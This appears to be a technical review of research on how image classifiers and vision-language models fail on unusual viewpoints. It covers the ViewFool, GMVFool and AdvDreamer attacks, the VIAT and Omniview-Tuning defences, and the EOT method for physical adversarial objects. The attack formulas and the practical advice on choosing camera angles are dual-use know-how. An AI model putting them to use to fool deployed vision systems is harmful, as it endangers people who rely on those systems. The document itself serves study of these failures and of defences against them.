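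The selection of pictures makes the networks look worse than they would on random poses. An EfficientNet had mislabelled 45 of the 96 unusual poses, and its wrong answer was used as the alternative label for each of these. The five image-only networks averaged 54.2% on these and 80.0% on the rest. Ollikka and colleagues put EfficientNet's failure rate on random poses at 14.5%. If the mislabelled poses made up that share of the set, the five networks would average about 76%, still far below the accuracy of people with no time limit.

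People who had only 40 milliseconds did about as badly as the image-only networks, but they made different mistakes. The networks' errors were more similar to each other than to people's. For example, all the image-only networks labelled a turned stretcher "matchstick", while most people got it right. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the networks relied on details such as the stretcher's thin legs and ignored its overall shape.

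### Newer models and harder questions

The vision-language models in that comparison are now several generations old. Many newer viewpoint tests measure whether a model can identify the viewing angle or work out how several views fit together, rather than whether it can recognise the object.

*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) tested nine open models on pictures of an object before and after a turn. The models scored 84.2% when judging whether the object had turned, but only 39.2% when choosing the rough size of the turn, where guessing would give 33.3% and people scored 88.9%. Proprietary models did better but showed the same pattern. *RotBench* (2025) found a related weakness with whole photographs that had been rotated. Most of the models it tested recognised an upside-down picture, but all of them had trouble identifying turns of 90 and 270 degrees.

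A classifier can label a mug correctly from every side without keeping track of the angle, so low scores on these tests don't imply wrong labels. But a model that loses track of the angle may do badly at relating one view to another. In *PROGRESSLM* (2026), vision-language models had to judge how far a task had progressed by comparing a picture with a demonstration. Most did considerably worse when the two came from different camera positions. *OneScene-Bench* (2026) found that both open and proprietary models struggle to match objects between views of one scene and to notice when the views contradict each other.

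The strongest current models do much better on at least some spatial problems. *AdaLoop* (2026) reports results on 24 kinds of visual puzzle, some of which involve folding and three-dimensional views. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 92.6% of them, Google's Gemini 4 Argon 87.6% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 71.3%. Their scores fell to 80.6%, 73.0% and 48.7% on puzzles unlike the standard ones.

Training on several views of the same scene may help more than the Toybox experiment suggested. *Human-level 3D shape perception emerges from multi-view learning* (2026) tested networks on inferring three-dimensional shape from images. VGGT, which learned from multiple views, did as well as people, but CLIP and two other widely used networks that learned from single images did not at any size tested.

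### Labels that flip after a small change

The results so far are mostly averages over large changes of angle, but a classifier can also change its answer when the camera barely moves. In *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019) took one frame from each of 3,139 videos, along with up to ten frames on either side (about 0.3 seconds each way). After human reviewers removed neighbouring frames that looked noticeably different, the researchers compared accuracy on the original frames with accuracy on the worst frame from each group, which counts a classifier as correct only if it labels every frame in the group correctly.

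On one of the two video collections, a standard ImageNet network labelled 67.5% of the original frames correctly but got every frame right in only 52.5% of the groups of neighbouring frames. The best network, which had also trained on video frames, scored 84.8% and 70.2%. Errors in neighbouring frames are strongly correlated. If they were independent, a network with 67.5% accuracy would almost never label 20 frames in a row correctly, but the standard network did so in more than half of the groups.

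The camera's position changed between frames, but objects also moved, and focus and video compression varied. Training on noisy, blurred or compressed images didn't shrink the drop in accuracy, which suggests that image quality wasn't the main cause. Adversarial training helped a little. On the second collection, an adversarially trained network lost 10.4 points instead of 13.2, though it was less accurate to begin with.

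These networks date from 2019 or earlier, but later models have the same weakness. In *The Bare Necessities* (2024), CLIP labelled the same computer monitor a "power strip" from one position and a "paper cutter" from another, and its label could change even between very similar views. It often labelled an object correctly from only one or a few views. *Memory-Augmented Vision-Language Agents for Persistent and Semantically Consistent Object Captioning* (2026) reports that vision-language models often describe the same object inconsistently from different viewpoints.

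Michalkiewicz and colleagues looked for unstable views more systematically, using renderings of 8,200 household objects at 5-degree steps around a full circle. They measured how much a network's features, the numbers it computes to represent an image, changed between neighbouring views. They classed roughly the most unstable 3% of views as unstable, or about two of the 72 views of an average object. Some of these were rare views, and others were accidental views, in which the camera's position hides the object's structure, as when a painting is seen exactly edge-on.

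On the renderings, CLIP's top five guesses included the right category for 68.7% of stable views, 42.6% of rare ones and 3.0% of accidental ones. On videos of real objects, its first guess was right for 78.6%, 68.5% and 48.4% of the same three kinds of view, respectively. The camera's height and the lighting also varied between renderings, and the unstable video frames included blurred and partly hidden objects, so the angle doesn't explain the whole difference.

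Further training removes some of these errors. With an extra layer trained on the same kinds of object, SigLIP correctly labelled 99.9% of stable views and 99.1% of rare views in the videos, but only 81.2% of accidental views, probably because some of those images don't contain enough information to identify the object. In the renderings, its accuracy still fell from 96.0% to 81.8% on rare views.

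Misclassifying both unstable views of every object would lower a classifier's average accuracy over all 72 views by less than three percentage points. But an attacker who can choose the camera position needs only one of those unstable views and can search for it.

The nine networks in this study agreed moderately about which views were accidental but very little about which were rare. On average, only 12% of the views that were rare for at least one of two networks were rare for both. A camera position that is bad for one classifier may therefore be harmless for another. Ollikka and colleagues found that networks share errors, which suggests that classifiers may have bad positions in common, but they compared wrong labels, whereas Michalkiewicz and colleagues compared unstable features.

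### Equal accuracy, different consistency

Average accuracy over views is the share of photographs that a classifier labels correctly. Consistency is the share of objects that it gives the same label from every view. Suppose two models each label 12 objects from 12 views and mislabel 12 of the 144 photographs, so both have an average accuracy of about 92%. Model A calls one mug a bowl in all 12 of its photographs, so its consistency is 100%. Model B mislabels one photograph of each object, so its consistency is 0%.

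| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Consistency | 100% | 0% |
| Objects with at least one wrong view | 1 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Objects wrong from every view | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Objects right by majority vote | 11 of 12 | 12 of 12 |

An attacker who can choose the view can fool model B on every object without altering anything, but can fool model A on only one. Taking a majority vote over the views corrects all of model B's mistakes. Voting can't correct model A's mistake, because model A gives every photograph of that mug the same wrong label.

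Consistency is not a useful measure on its own, since a classifier that labelled every object a mug would score 100%. *Consistent Yet Wrong* (2026) found that several vision-language models gave nearly the same distance estimates from different viewpoints and were badly wrong each time. Measuring consistency can also penalise harmless variation. CLIP labelled one piece of furniture an "armchair", a "sofa chair" and a "couch" in similar views, which a strict count would treat much like labelling a monitor a paper cutter.

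*Objaverse* uses a different pair of measures. It renders each object in 12 random orientations, then compares a classifier's accuracy on one random orientation with the share of objects it gets right in at least one of the 12. A classifier that gets some view of an object right can recognise that object, so its failures on the other views are more likely to come from the angle. In the table above, model B gets at least one view right for every object, while model A does so for only 11.

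### What an attack has to beat

Success rates for attacks across views need a baseline for the same reason. Suppose a classifier mislabels three of 12 photographs of an untouched mug, and nine of 12 after someone paints a pattern on it. The untargeted success rate is 75%, but the classifier already mislabelled a quarter of the photographs without the paint. If it mislabels those same three views again, the paint changed six of the nine correct labels, or 67%. The paint could also have changed all nine correct labels and corrected the other three. The totals can't distinguish these cases, so each photograph of the painted mug has to be compared with one of the untouched mug taken from the same camera position in the same lighting.

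For a targeted attack, the baseline is how often the classifier gives the unaltered object the chosen wrong label. This is usually close to zero for an unrelated label, such as "rifle" for a turtle, but it may be higher for "bowl" when the camera looks down into a mug.

The baseline also has to count errors the same way the attack counts successes. In Shankar and colleagues' first video collection, the standard network misclassified 32.5% of the original frames, but it misclassified at least one frame in 47.5% of the groups. If one misclassified frame in a group counts as a success, an attack therefore has to succeed in more than 47.5% of groups to beat the baseline.

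## Can an attacker succeed by choosing only the viewpoint?

In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) searched for poses in which a classifier would mislabel unaltered objects. An attacker needs only one such pose, so a wider choice of views can only help. The researchers rendered 30 detailed 3D models of vehicles and street objects, such as a school bus and a traffic light, against a plain background. Inception-v3, an ImageNet network, correctly labelled 83.2% of the pictures taken from 36 common views per object.

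They then put each object in random poses, with any rotation about all three axes and any position that kept its centre in the picture. For the median object, Inception-v3 labelled only 3.09% of these pictures correctly. Distance contributed to the errors as well as angle, because a random pose could put the object several times further away than in the common views, and most of the correct answers came from nearby objects. Inception-v3 would make far fewer errors than this on pictures taken by someone walking around a bus at a normal distance.

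Alcorn and colleagues also started from random poses that the network classified correctly and changed one parameter at a time. The smallest rotation that caused an error was typically between 8 and 10 degrees. Because correctly classified poses were so rare, many of the starting poses were probably close to a failing one, so causing an error from an ordinary front view may take a larger rotation.

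A targeted attack was also possible, though only for some labels. For each object, the researchers took the 50 wrong labels that random search had produced most often. They then changed each pose parameter slightly, measured how the score for the chosen label changed, and moved the object in the direction that raised that score. This reached the chosen label in 92% of attempts, compared with 78% for random search. An attacker who can't change an object's shape or colours can only target labels for things the object resembles from some viewpoint.

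The poses that fooled Inception-v3 with high confidence also fooled two other ImageNet networks, AlexNet 99.9% of the time and ResNet-50 99.4% of the time. YOLOv3, an object detector, mislabelled 75.5% of these poses. The AlexNet result is weak evidence of transfer, because AlexNet also mislabelled 99.67% of random poses of the same objects. A better test of transfer would use a classifier that gets most random views right.

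### How ViewFool searches for a bad view

Alcorn and colleagues needed a 3D model of each object, which an attacker usually doesn't have. *ViewFool* (Dong, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) instead uses about 100 pictures of the object to train a neural radiance field (NeRF). This is a network that takes a point in space and a viewing direction and outputs a colour and a density. To compute a pixel, the renderer follows the line of sight into the scene and adds up the colours along it, giving less weight to points hidden behind dense material. The NeRF can then produce pictures from viewpoints that the original pictures don't include.

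Six numbers describe the camera: its angle around the object, its height angle, its sideways tilt and three small shifts in position. The camera may go all the way round, but the other numbers have limits, which are meant to keep the object recognisable to people. ViewFool looks for a whole distribution $p(v)$ of camera positions $v$ that fool the classifier, by solving

$$\max_{p(v)}\ \mathbb{E}_{v\sim p(v)}\big[\mathcal{L}(f(R(v)),\,y)\big]+\lambda\,H(p(v))$$

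Here $R(v)$ is the rendered picture, $f$ the classifier, $y$ the true label and $\mathcal{L}$ the loss. The first term is larger for positions from which the classifier does badly. The second contains the entropy $H$, which is larger for wider distributions, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the second term.

Without the entropy term, the best solution would be the single position with the highest loss. An attacker can't place a real camera that precisely. The NeRF's picture also differs slightly from the real object, and the classifier might fail at that position only because of a rendering error. The same error is unlikely to fool it across a wide range of positions.

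In principle, ViewFool could compute how the loss changes with the camera position by working backwards through the renderer. But this would take more than 300 gigabytes of graphics memory for a single picture of 400 by 400 pixels. ViewFool uses search gradients instead, which need only forward passes. It draws 50 camera positions from the current distribution, renders them and records the classifier's loss on each. If a position lies $\varepsilon$ standard deviations from the mean $\mu$, the update for the loss term is

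$$\nabla_\mu=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}\cdot\sigma\varepsilon\big],\qquad \nabla_\sigma=\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathcal{L}\cdot\tfrac{\sigma(\varepsilon^2-1)}{2}\Big]$$

The mean therefore moves towards positions with a high loss. The standard deviation $\sigma$ grows if losses are higher more than one standard deviation from the mean, and shrinks if they are higher within that distance. These formulas apply before a final step that squeezes the numbers into the permitted range. After 100 steps, ViewFool has rendered and classified 5,000 pictures. The attack is black-box because it needs only the classifier's scores.

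### How much the search adds

Dong and colleagues tested ViewFool on 100 synthetic objects, which let them compare the NeRF's pictures with direct renderings of the original models. They attacked ResNet-50, which is a convolutional network, and ViT-B/16, a transformer, which splits the image into patches and relates them to one another. The table gives the share of pictures that each network mislabelled:

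| Pictures | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| The views used to train the NeRF | 19.3% | 20.7% |
| Random views within the attack's limits | 54.0% | 47.5% |
| Views drawn from ViewFool's distribution | 88.8% | 82.1% |
| Centre of the distribution, NeRF picture | 98% | 92% |
| Centre of the distribution, original model | 91% | 88% |

Placing the camera at random within the allowed limits raises ResNet-50's error rate by 35 percentage points, and searching for positions that fool the model raises it by another 35. An attacker could therefore often have fooled ResNet-50 by taking a few random photographs.

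The entropy term worked as intended. With it, the centre of the distribution fooled ResNet-50 in 98% of NeRF pictures and 91% of direct renderings, compared with 96% and 87% without it.

Views found against ResNet-50 also fooled nine other classifiers, at rates from 59.6% (Swin-B, a transformer) to 90.4% (Mixer-B). These rates should be compared with how often the same networks fail on random views, which a later study by largely the same group measured for some of them, using other objects. EfficientNet-B0 mislabelled 79.2% of random views in that study, so its 82.6% error rate on the views found against ResNet-50 is hardly evidence of transfer. Swin-B mislabelled only 19.9% of random views and DeiT-B, another transformer, 32.3%, but their error rates on the transferred views were 59.6% and 69.4%. An attacker could therefore fool these two much more often by searching for bad views on a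 different network than by picking views at random. These results suggest that networks get many of the same views wrong, although Michalkiewicz and colleagues found little agreement between networks about which views are rare.

### Real photographs and ImageNet-V

Dong and colleagues then tried ViewFool on eight real objects. They placed each one on white paper, photographed it 100 times with a phone, and trained a NeRF on the photographs. After ViewFool had found a bad camera position, they filmed the object from around that position and ran ResNet-50 on 100 frames. The network mislabelled every frame for four of the objects, including a toy school bus, and between 81% and 99% of frames for three others. It labelled the eighth object, an orange, correctly in all 100 frames, probably because an orange looks much the same from every angle. Alcorn and colleagues had also found that ball-shaped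 objects were much easier to recognise in random poses.

On average, ResNet-50 mislabelled 84% of the frames. Dong and colleagues show that it could recognise each object from an ordinary angle, but they give no error rate for ordinary videos of the same objects, so it's unclear how much of the 84% was due to the search. Without the white paper, they also found bad views of a chair, a keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light.

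ImageNet-V was built to test more classifiers. It contains 10,000 pictures, 100 for each synthetic object, with viewpoints drawn from the distributions that ViewFool had found against ResNet-50. Most of the 40 classifiers tested scored 70% to 80% on natural views, but the best score on ImageNet-V was 49.85%, from a very large transformer. Adversarial training against pixel changes did not help much, nor did several kinds of image augmentation.

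Newer networks do much better on ImageNet-V. MetaCLIP, a 2023 network trained on captioned images, scores 77.3% without any special training on viewpoints. However, ImageNet-V contains views chosen to fool ResNet-50, so this score measures how well MetaCLIP handles views chosen against a different network. A search against MetaCLIP would probably find views that fool it more often.

### Training a classifier on its worst views

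A classifier can be trained on the views that fool it, as in ordinary adversarial training. Alcorn and colleagues tried this with AlexNet and their 30 objects. The error rate on random poses fell from 99.67% to 6.7% for those objects, but only from 99.81% to 89.2% for seven other objects from the same classes. The network had learned to recognise the 3D models it was trained on from every side, but little of this carried over to new ones.

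Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Viewpoint-Invariant Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training*, used more objects. They plotted ResNet-50's loss against the camera angle and found several separate regions where the loss was high. ViewFool's distribution has a single peak, so it usually covers only one of these regions, and a network trained on its output may still be weak in the others. Their search method, GMVFool, uses a mixture of several bell-shaped distributions, each with its own centre, width and weight. With five components, it covered a much wider range of views than ViewFool and fooled ResNet-50 about as often (91.6% and 91.5%).

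Their training method, viewpoint-invariant adversarial training (VIAT), solves a minimax problem over the network's parameters $W$ and a distribution of views $p_i$ for each object $i$:

$$\min_W\ \sum_i\ \max_{p_i}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{v\sim p_i}\big[\mathcal{L}(f_W(R_i(v)),\,y_i)\big]+\lambda H(p_i)\Big]$$

The inner maximisation uses GMVFool to find bad views for the current network, and the outer minimisation adjusts the network to label those views correctly. Repeating the whole search at every training step would take far too long, so VIAT updates the distribution for only one object per class in each pass through the data. It also lets objects of the same class borrow each other's distributions. This works because bad views of similar objects resemble each other. Four different sofas, for instance, had nearly the same bad regions. (An attacker can exploit this too, by searching on one sofa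 and photographing another.)

Ruan and colleagues trained on a new collection called IM3D, with ten synthetic objects in each of 100 ImageNet classes. They kept one object per class for testing and mixed the rendered views with ordinary photographs. The table compares the accuracy of VIAT with that of simpler ways of adding views:

| Training | ResNet-50, ordinary photographs | ResNet-50, GMVFool views | ViT-B/16, ordinary photographs | ViT-B/16, GMVFool views |
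|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 85.6% | 9.0% | 92.9% | 29.1% |
| Common views added | 85.8% | 19.3% | 92.8% | 46.5% |
| Random views added | 85.8% | 33.5% | 92.8% | 67.3% |
| VIAT | 85.7% | 59.6% | 92.6% | 83.1% |

Adversarial training against pixel changes often lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, but VIAT barely does. Adding random views, which requires no search, provides about half of VIAT's improvement for ResNet-50 and 71% for ViT-B/16. Even after VIAT, ResNet-50 mislabels 40% of the bad views and ViT-B/16 mislabels 17%, so an attacker who can keep trying can still fool either one easily.

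The gains on real photographs were much smaller. On videos of five kinds of everyday object, VIAT raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 2.3 points on average, with mugs rising from 97.7% to 99.1% and chairs from 38.8% to 39.8%. On ObjectNet, accuracy rose from 35.9% to 37.4%. Nobody had chosen these pictures to fool the network, so there were fewer viewpoint errors to correct. But the network still misclassified about 60% of the chair pictures after VIAT, so training on renderings may not transfer well to photographs.

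Ruan and colleagues also attacked ViT-B/16 with GMVFool to build ImageNet-V+, a set of about 100,000 bad views of the IM3D objects. The best of 40 ordinary classifiers scored 29.4% on it. VIAT raised ViT-B/16's score from 11.8% to 75.5%, but ResNet-50's only from 15.7% to 31.3%. These scores probably overstate how well VIAT works on new objects, because ImageNet-V+ draws on all 1,000 IM3D objects and VIAT's training used 900 of them. The results on held-out objects in the table above are a fairer test.

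The defence is also slow to train. *Omniview-Tuning*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, reports that training ResNet-50 with VIAT on 1,000 objects takes about 400 hours on a graphics processor. Attacks have become faster. Dong and colleagues needed about 6.5 hours to train each NeRF and 4.5 hours to search it. GMVFool's search takes three minutes, compared with eight hours for ViewFool on the same processor, probably in large part because it uses a faster kind of NeRF.

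### What ViewRS guarantees

GMVFool may miss bad views that a better search would find. *Improving Viewpoint Robustness for Visual Recognition via Adversarial Training* (2023), an extended version by Ruan, Dong and colleagues, therefore adds a certificate called ViewRS, which holds against any search. ViewRS adapts randomised smoothing, a method for certifying classifiers against pixel changes. The smoothed classifier renders the object from many camera positions scattered at random around the given one and averages the network's outputs. If the camera moves slightly, the old and new distributions of positions mostly overlap, so the average can only change gradually.

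Suppose the scatter follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the averaged scores of the leading label and the runner-up are $p_A$ and $p_B$. The leading label then can't change as long as the camera moves by less than

$$r=\frac{\sigma}{2}\big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\big)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations. Ruan and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.1, in units where 1 is half of each parameter's permitted range. If "mug" averages 0.9 and "bowl" 0.1, the radius is about 0.13.

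A radius of 0.1 allows a turn of up to 18, 7 or 3 degrees, depending on the axis, if no other parameter changes. But the radius limits the combined change in all six parameters. If all six change by an equal share, each can change by only 41% as much, which reduces the 18-degree turn to about 7 degrees.

For ResNet-50, VIAT raised the average certified radius from 0.105 to 0.150 and the certified accuracy from 41% to 77%. For ViT-B/16, it raised the radius from 0.167 to 0.201 and the accuracy from 78% to 94%. The test limits how large the radius can get because it used 1,000 random views per object and allowed a 0.1% chance of error. Even if a network labels all 1,000 views correctly, the test shows only that its true success rate is at least 99.3%, which gives a radius of about 0.25. The test therefore could not certify any classifier for more than about 44 degrees to either side.

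The certificate starts from one natural view of each object, so it doesn't cover the views from behind or underneath where many of the failures occur. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier and to NeRF pictures. A system that receives a single photograph of a real mug can't compute the smoothed classifier's average over nearby views, because it would need a 3D model of the mug or many more photographs. An attacker who paints the mug changes every picture in the average, which the theorem doesn't allow for.

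### Vision-language models

Larger models trained on captioned images are harder to fool this way, but bad views still lower their accuracy. Ruan and colleagues tested several on ImageNet-V+. CLIP ViT-L/14 scored 82.0% on ordinary ImageNet photographs of the same classes, 76.2% on unselected views of the IM3D objects and 48.5% on the bad views. The best model, a version of BLIP-2 with 1.2 billion parameters, scored 77.4%, 83.8% and 57.9% on the same three sets. The bad views were found by attacking ViT-B/16, so a search against BLIP-2 itself could lower its score further.

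VIAT would take too much computation for models of this size. In *Omniview-Tuning*, Ruan, Dong and colleagues (2024) avoid both the NeRF and the search. They collected 4.6 million captioned pictures of nearly 100,000 objects, each seen from many sides. For each object, their method averages the model's features over all the views, finds the five views whose features are furthest from that average, and trains the model to bring those five closer to it. It updates only a few per cent of the parameters, which saves computation and helps preserve what the model has already learned.

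For the largest OpenCLIP model (an open version of CLIP), this raised accuracy from 65.7% to 72.2% on ImageNet-V and from 53.2% to 69.8% on ImageNet-V+. The second gain may be inflated because the training pictures come partly from IM3D, the source of ImageNet-V+. The method also lowered accuracy on some other tests, which is partly hidden when results are averaged. With the smallest OpenCLIP model, accuracy fell from 75.8% to 65.0% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, and from 61.0% to 50.3% on ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects. The largest model lost 4.5 and 3.2 points on these two tests.

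*AdvDreamer Unveils* (Ruan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) made the attack easier by starting from a single photograph. AdvDreamer cuts out the object, fills in the background and estimates the object's full 3D shape with a generative model. It then turns, shifts or resizes the object and blends it back into the scene. It searches for changes that weaken the match between the picture and its true label, as measured by a pair of image and text encoders like CLIP's. A separate network, trained on 120,000 rated pictures, penalises results that look unnatural. Without this network, the search tended to produce distorted objects, which would fool a model for reasons unrelated to viewpoint.

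The recognition performance of OpenCLIP and BLIP-2 fell by 65% to 80% on these pictures. GPT-4o's performance at describing the pictures or answering questions about them fell by nearly 50%, even though the search had no access to GPT-4o. The researchers also reproduced some of the bad poses with real objects. But the generative model fills in the sides of the object that the photograph doesn't show, so some of the errors may come from getting its shape wrong. GPT-4o is also several generations old. Newer models are more accurate on unusual views on average, but that average doesn't show how accurate they are on the worst view an attacker can find.

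### Who controls the camera?

An attacker who uploads a photograph to a website controls the camera, so they can film a circle around the object and submit whichever frame fools the classifier, without needing a NeRF. The website can make this harder by limiting attempts or asking for several photographs.

When the camera is fixed, as at a shop's self-checkout, the attacker can turn the object instead, which is much easier with a mug than with a bus.

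An attacker facing a moving camera, such as one on a car or robot, can influence the viewing angle but can't hold it fixed, so the width of the region where the classifier fails matters a great deal. With the entropy term, ViewFool's distributions for ResNet-50 had standard deviations of about 22 degrees around the object, 7 degrees in height and 3 degrees in sideways tilt, and the model misclassified 89% of the views drawn from them. Without the entropy term, the standard deviations were 5, 2 and 2 degrees. The failing regions are therefore much wider, at least horizontally, than they would appear from a search for the single worst view.

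Suppose a car drives past a parked vehicle at 10 metres per second, 10 metres to one side, and its classifier mislabels the vehicle from any angle within 22 degrees of the worst one. If the worst angle is directly side-on, the error lasts about 0.8 seconds, or 24 frames at 30 frames per second. A vote over a few neighbouring frames would not correct an error that long, but the car's camera will also have captured the vehicle from better angles as it approached.

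Often nobody chooses the view. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* (2026) notes that collisions and other accidents commonly shift the cameras on robots. In such cases, the share of all views that the classifier gets wrong matters more than its result on the worst view. These two measures can differ widely for the same network. In Ruan and colleagues' tests, Swin-B mislabelled 20% of random views but 74% of those selected using ViewFool. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) places pose attacks on the boundary between adversarial robustness and ordinary generalisation to unfamiliar data, partly because the attacker need not keep the change small.

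### Does training on bad views protect against altered surfaces?

None of these studies measured whether a VIAT-trained network is also harder to fool with a painted pattern. Ruan and colleagues tested VIAT only on unaltered objects. A direct test would run the same EOT attack on a VIAT-trained network and an ordinary one, with the same perturbation budget, and compare the success rates across views.

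The linear model suggests that VIAT should give some protection against painted patterns, because it should raise the margin $m$ on the classifier's weakest views. This would hinder an attacker who needs to fool the classifier from only one view more than it would hinder an attacker who must fool it from every view. But VIAT trains against changes in only six camera parameters, whereas a painted pattern can change thousands of surface points independently. A network could learn to ignore the camera angle and stay just as sensitive to paint.

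Adversarial training against pixel changes can make a model worse at recognizing objects from bad viewpoints. In the experiments on Omniview-Tuning, Ruan and colleagues gave LLaVA, a model that describes images, different versions of CLIP as its visual component. With ordinary CLIP, LLaVA named the object correctly in 44.1% of its descriptions of ordinary photographs and 20.4% of its descriptions of ImageNet-V+ pictures, which show objects from bad viewpoints. With two versions of CLIP adversarially trained against pixel changes, its score dropped only slightly on ordinary photographs, to 41.9% and 42.1%, but fell to 8.7% and 12.7% on ImageNet-V+.

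## Do adversarial examples survive a change of viewpoint?

An attacker who can alter an object doesn't need to find a view that the classifier already gets wrong, but the alteration has to work from wherever the camera is. In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that it usually wouldn't. They found that altered stop signs mostly stopped fooling the detector when the camera moved, and suggested that such signs might pose little danger to self-driving cars. OpenAI published a counterexample within days, and the argument continued until the end of the year.

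### Stop signs at two distances

Lu and colleagues took 180 photographs of stop signs from a car. They cropped 100 of them to the sign and, to fool the object detector YOLO, altered each one in three ways: with the fast gradient sign method, with an iterative version of it, and with L-BFGS, an older optimisation method. They allowed large changes, so a failure was unlikely to mean that the changes had been too small. With the fast method, for example, each pixel value could change by 51 steps out of 255. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which for such small signs is like photographing a real one from a few metres away.

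They reported the destruction rate, which is the share of perturbations that worked on the image file but no longer worked in a photograph of the print:

| Attack on the detector | Destroyed at 0.5 m | Destroyed at 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 78% | 82% |
| Iterative | 32% | 86% |
| L-BFGS | 51% | 93% |

The iterative attack was the most effective of the three at close range, but one extra metre of distance removed most of its effect. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the pattern's fine detail, which a camera can't resolve from further away.

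However, the result at 1.5 metres is based on few signs. YOLO found 65% of the unaltered prints at 0.5 metres but 28% at 1.5 metres. Every percentage in the table matches a whole number of signs out of 65 or 28, so "86%" probably means 24 signs out of 28.

Distance didn't always weaken the attack. Lu and colleagues also computed perturbations against a traffic-sign classifier, using 30 other photographs. With the fast method, the destruction rate fell from 70% at 0.5 metres (apparently 14 of 20 signs) to 22% at 1.5 metres (apparently two of nine), so the attack worked better from further away. These patterns were coarser, and the researchers concluded that each pattern has a distance at which it works best. They apparently used YOLO to score these prints too, in which case the result shows how well the patterns transferred to a detector, not how well they would have fooled the classifier.

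For a more realistic test, they fixed larger prints to a real stop sign, drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen, and ran YOLO on two frames per second. YOLO rarely missed the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign "sports ball" in two frames and was right in all the others.

Lu and colleagues proposed that a car could take a rolling majority vote over its recent frames. A vote helps only if an altered sign fools the detector in fewer than half of the frames. The researchers had optimised each perturbation for a single image and had not tried to fool the detector in half or more of the frames. They asked whether anyone could construct examples that work under most viewing conditions.

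The researchers had also barely tested the effect of angle. In one laboratory trial, YOLO labelled an altered sign "toilet" from one angle at a distance of about 20 centimetres, but labelled it correctly from the other angles. They left a proper experiment on angle to future work.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's blog post *Robust adversarial inputs* (2017) also reported that ordinary adversarial examples are fragile. Inception-v3 labelled an altered picture of a cat "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by 0.2% restored the label "tabby cat". The fragility disappeared when OpenAI included random changes of scale and perspective in the optimisation. According to Quartz's *Instead of hacking self-driving cars, researchers are trying to hack the world*, OpenAI did the work in the five days after the Illinois paper came out. Nicolas Papernot had told Quartz that a more sophisticated attacker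 would probably design a pattern to work at different angles.

OpenAI's demonstration undermined Lu and colleagues' general argument that changing the view disrupts adversarial patterns. But it used a classifier and a flat picture, whereas Lu and colleagues had driven a detector past a sign, so it did not show that anyone could fool a detector in a moving car.

### How Expectation over Transformation works

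Athalye and colleagues developed the idea into a general method, EOT. The attacker first chooses a distribution $T$ of transformations. Each transformation $t$ stands for everything that happens between the object and the classifier's input, such as turning the object, lighting it and photographing it. The attacker then solves

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]<\varepsilon$$

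Here $x$ is the original image or texture, $x'$ is the altered one, $y^*$ is the target label, and $d$ measures how different two pictures are.

Because of the logarithm, the objective gives more weight to the views where the attack is doing worst. Raising the target's probability from 1% to 10% in one view improves the objective as much as raising it from 10% to 100% in another. But the objective is an average, so the solution may leave a few views correctly labelled. The limit on the change is also an average, so the pattern may be more noticeable from some angles than from others.

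In practice, Athalye and colleagues replaced the fixed limit with a penalty:

$$\max_{x'}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P(y^*\mid t(x'))-\lambda\,\big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x'))-\mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

LAB describes colours with three numbers, chosen so that the straight-line distance between two colours roughly matches how different they look to people. A larger $\lambda$ makes the pattern less visible but also less likely to fool the classifier. The researchers tried four values of $\lambda$ for each 3D object and target label.

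Nobody can compute the average over all possible poses exactly, so EOT estimates it from a random sample and draws new poses at every step. For 3D objects, each step used 40 poses. Setting up a new pose is slow, so up to 32 of the 40 could be reused from the previous step.

For a single pose, the rendered picture is a linear function of the texture:

$$t(x)=Mx+b$$

The matrix $M$ holds the weights that link texture pixels to picture pixels, and $b$ is the background. Athalye and colleagues modified an ordinary 3D renderer to report which part of the texture each screen pixel shows, which gives them $M$ without having to differentiate through the renderer itself. If $g_i$ is the gradient of the objective with respect to the picture's pixels in pose $i$, then by the chain rule the gradient for the texture, averaged over $n$ poses, is

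$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i^{\top} g_i$$

Like the linear model of the all-view attack, EOT adds up the gradients from the views, so gradients that push the same patch in opposite directions cancel. But EOT recomputes the gradients after every step, so it can follow a curved decision boundary.

Drawing new poses also helps prevent the pattern from working only on the pictures used to make it. Lu and colleagues ran into this problem later in 2017, when they optimised a pattern on a face using a fixed set of 60 video frames. A small perturbation hid the face from a detector in all 60, but the detector still found it in 16 of 20 frames from a new video. With a much larger perturbation, the detector found the face in only one of the 20.

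### A thousand pictures, a turtle and a baseball

Athalye and colleagues first tested EOT on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, each with a randomly chosen target label. The transformations shrank a picture by up to 10% or enlarged it by up to 40%, rotated it by up to 22.5 degrees in either direction, shifted it, and changed its brightness and noise. For the 3D tests, they made patterns for 20 target labels on each of ten computer models, including a barrel, a sofa and a taxi. The simulated object could turn in any direction. They also had two objects 3D-printed in colour, a turtle with the target label "rifle" and a baseball with the target label "espresso", and took 100 photographs of each.

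| | Correct before | Correct after | Target label after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 flat images | 70.0% | 0.9% | 96.4% |
| 200 object and target pairs | 68.8% | 1.1% | 83.4% |
| Printed turtle | 100% | 2% | 82% |
| Printed baseball | 100% | 10% | 59% |

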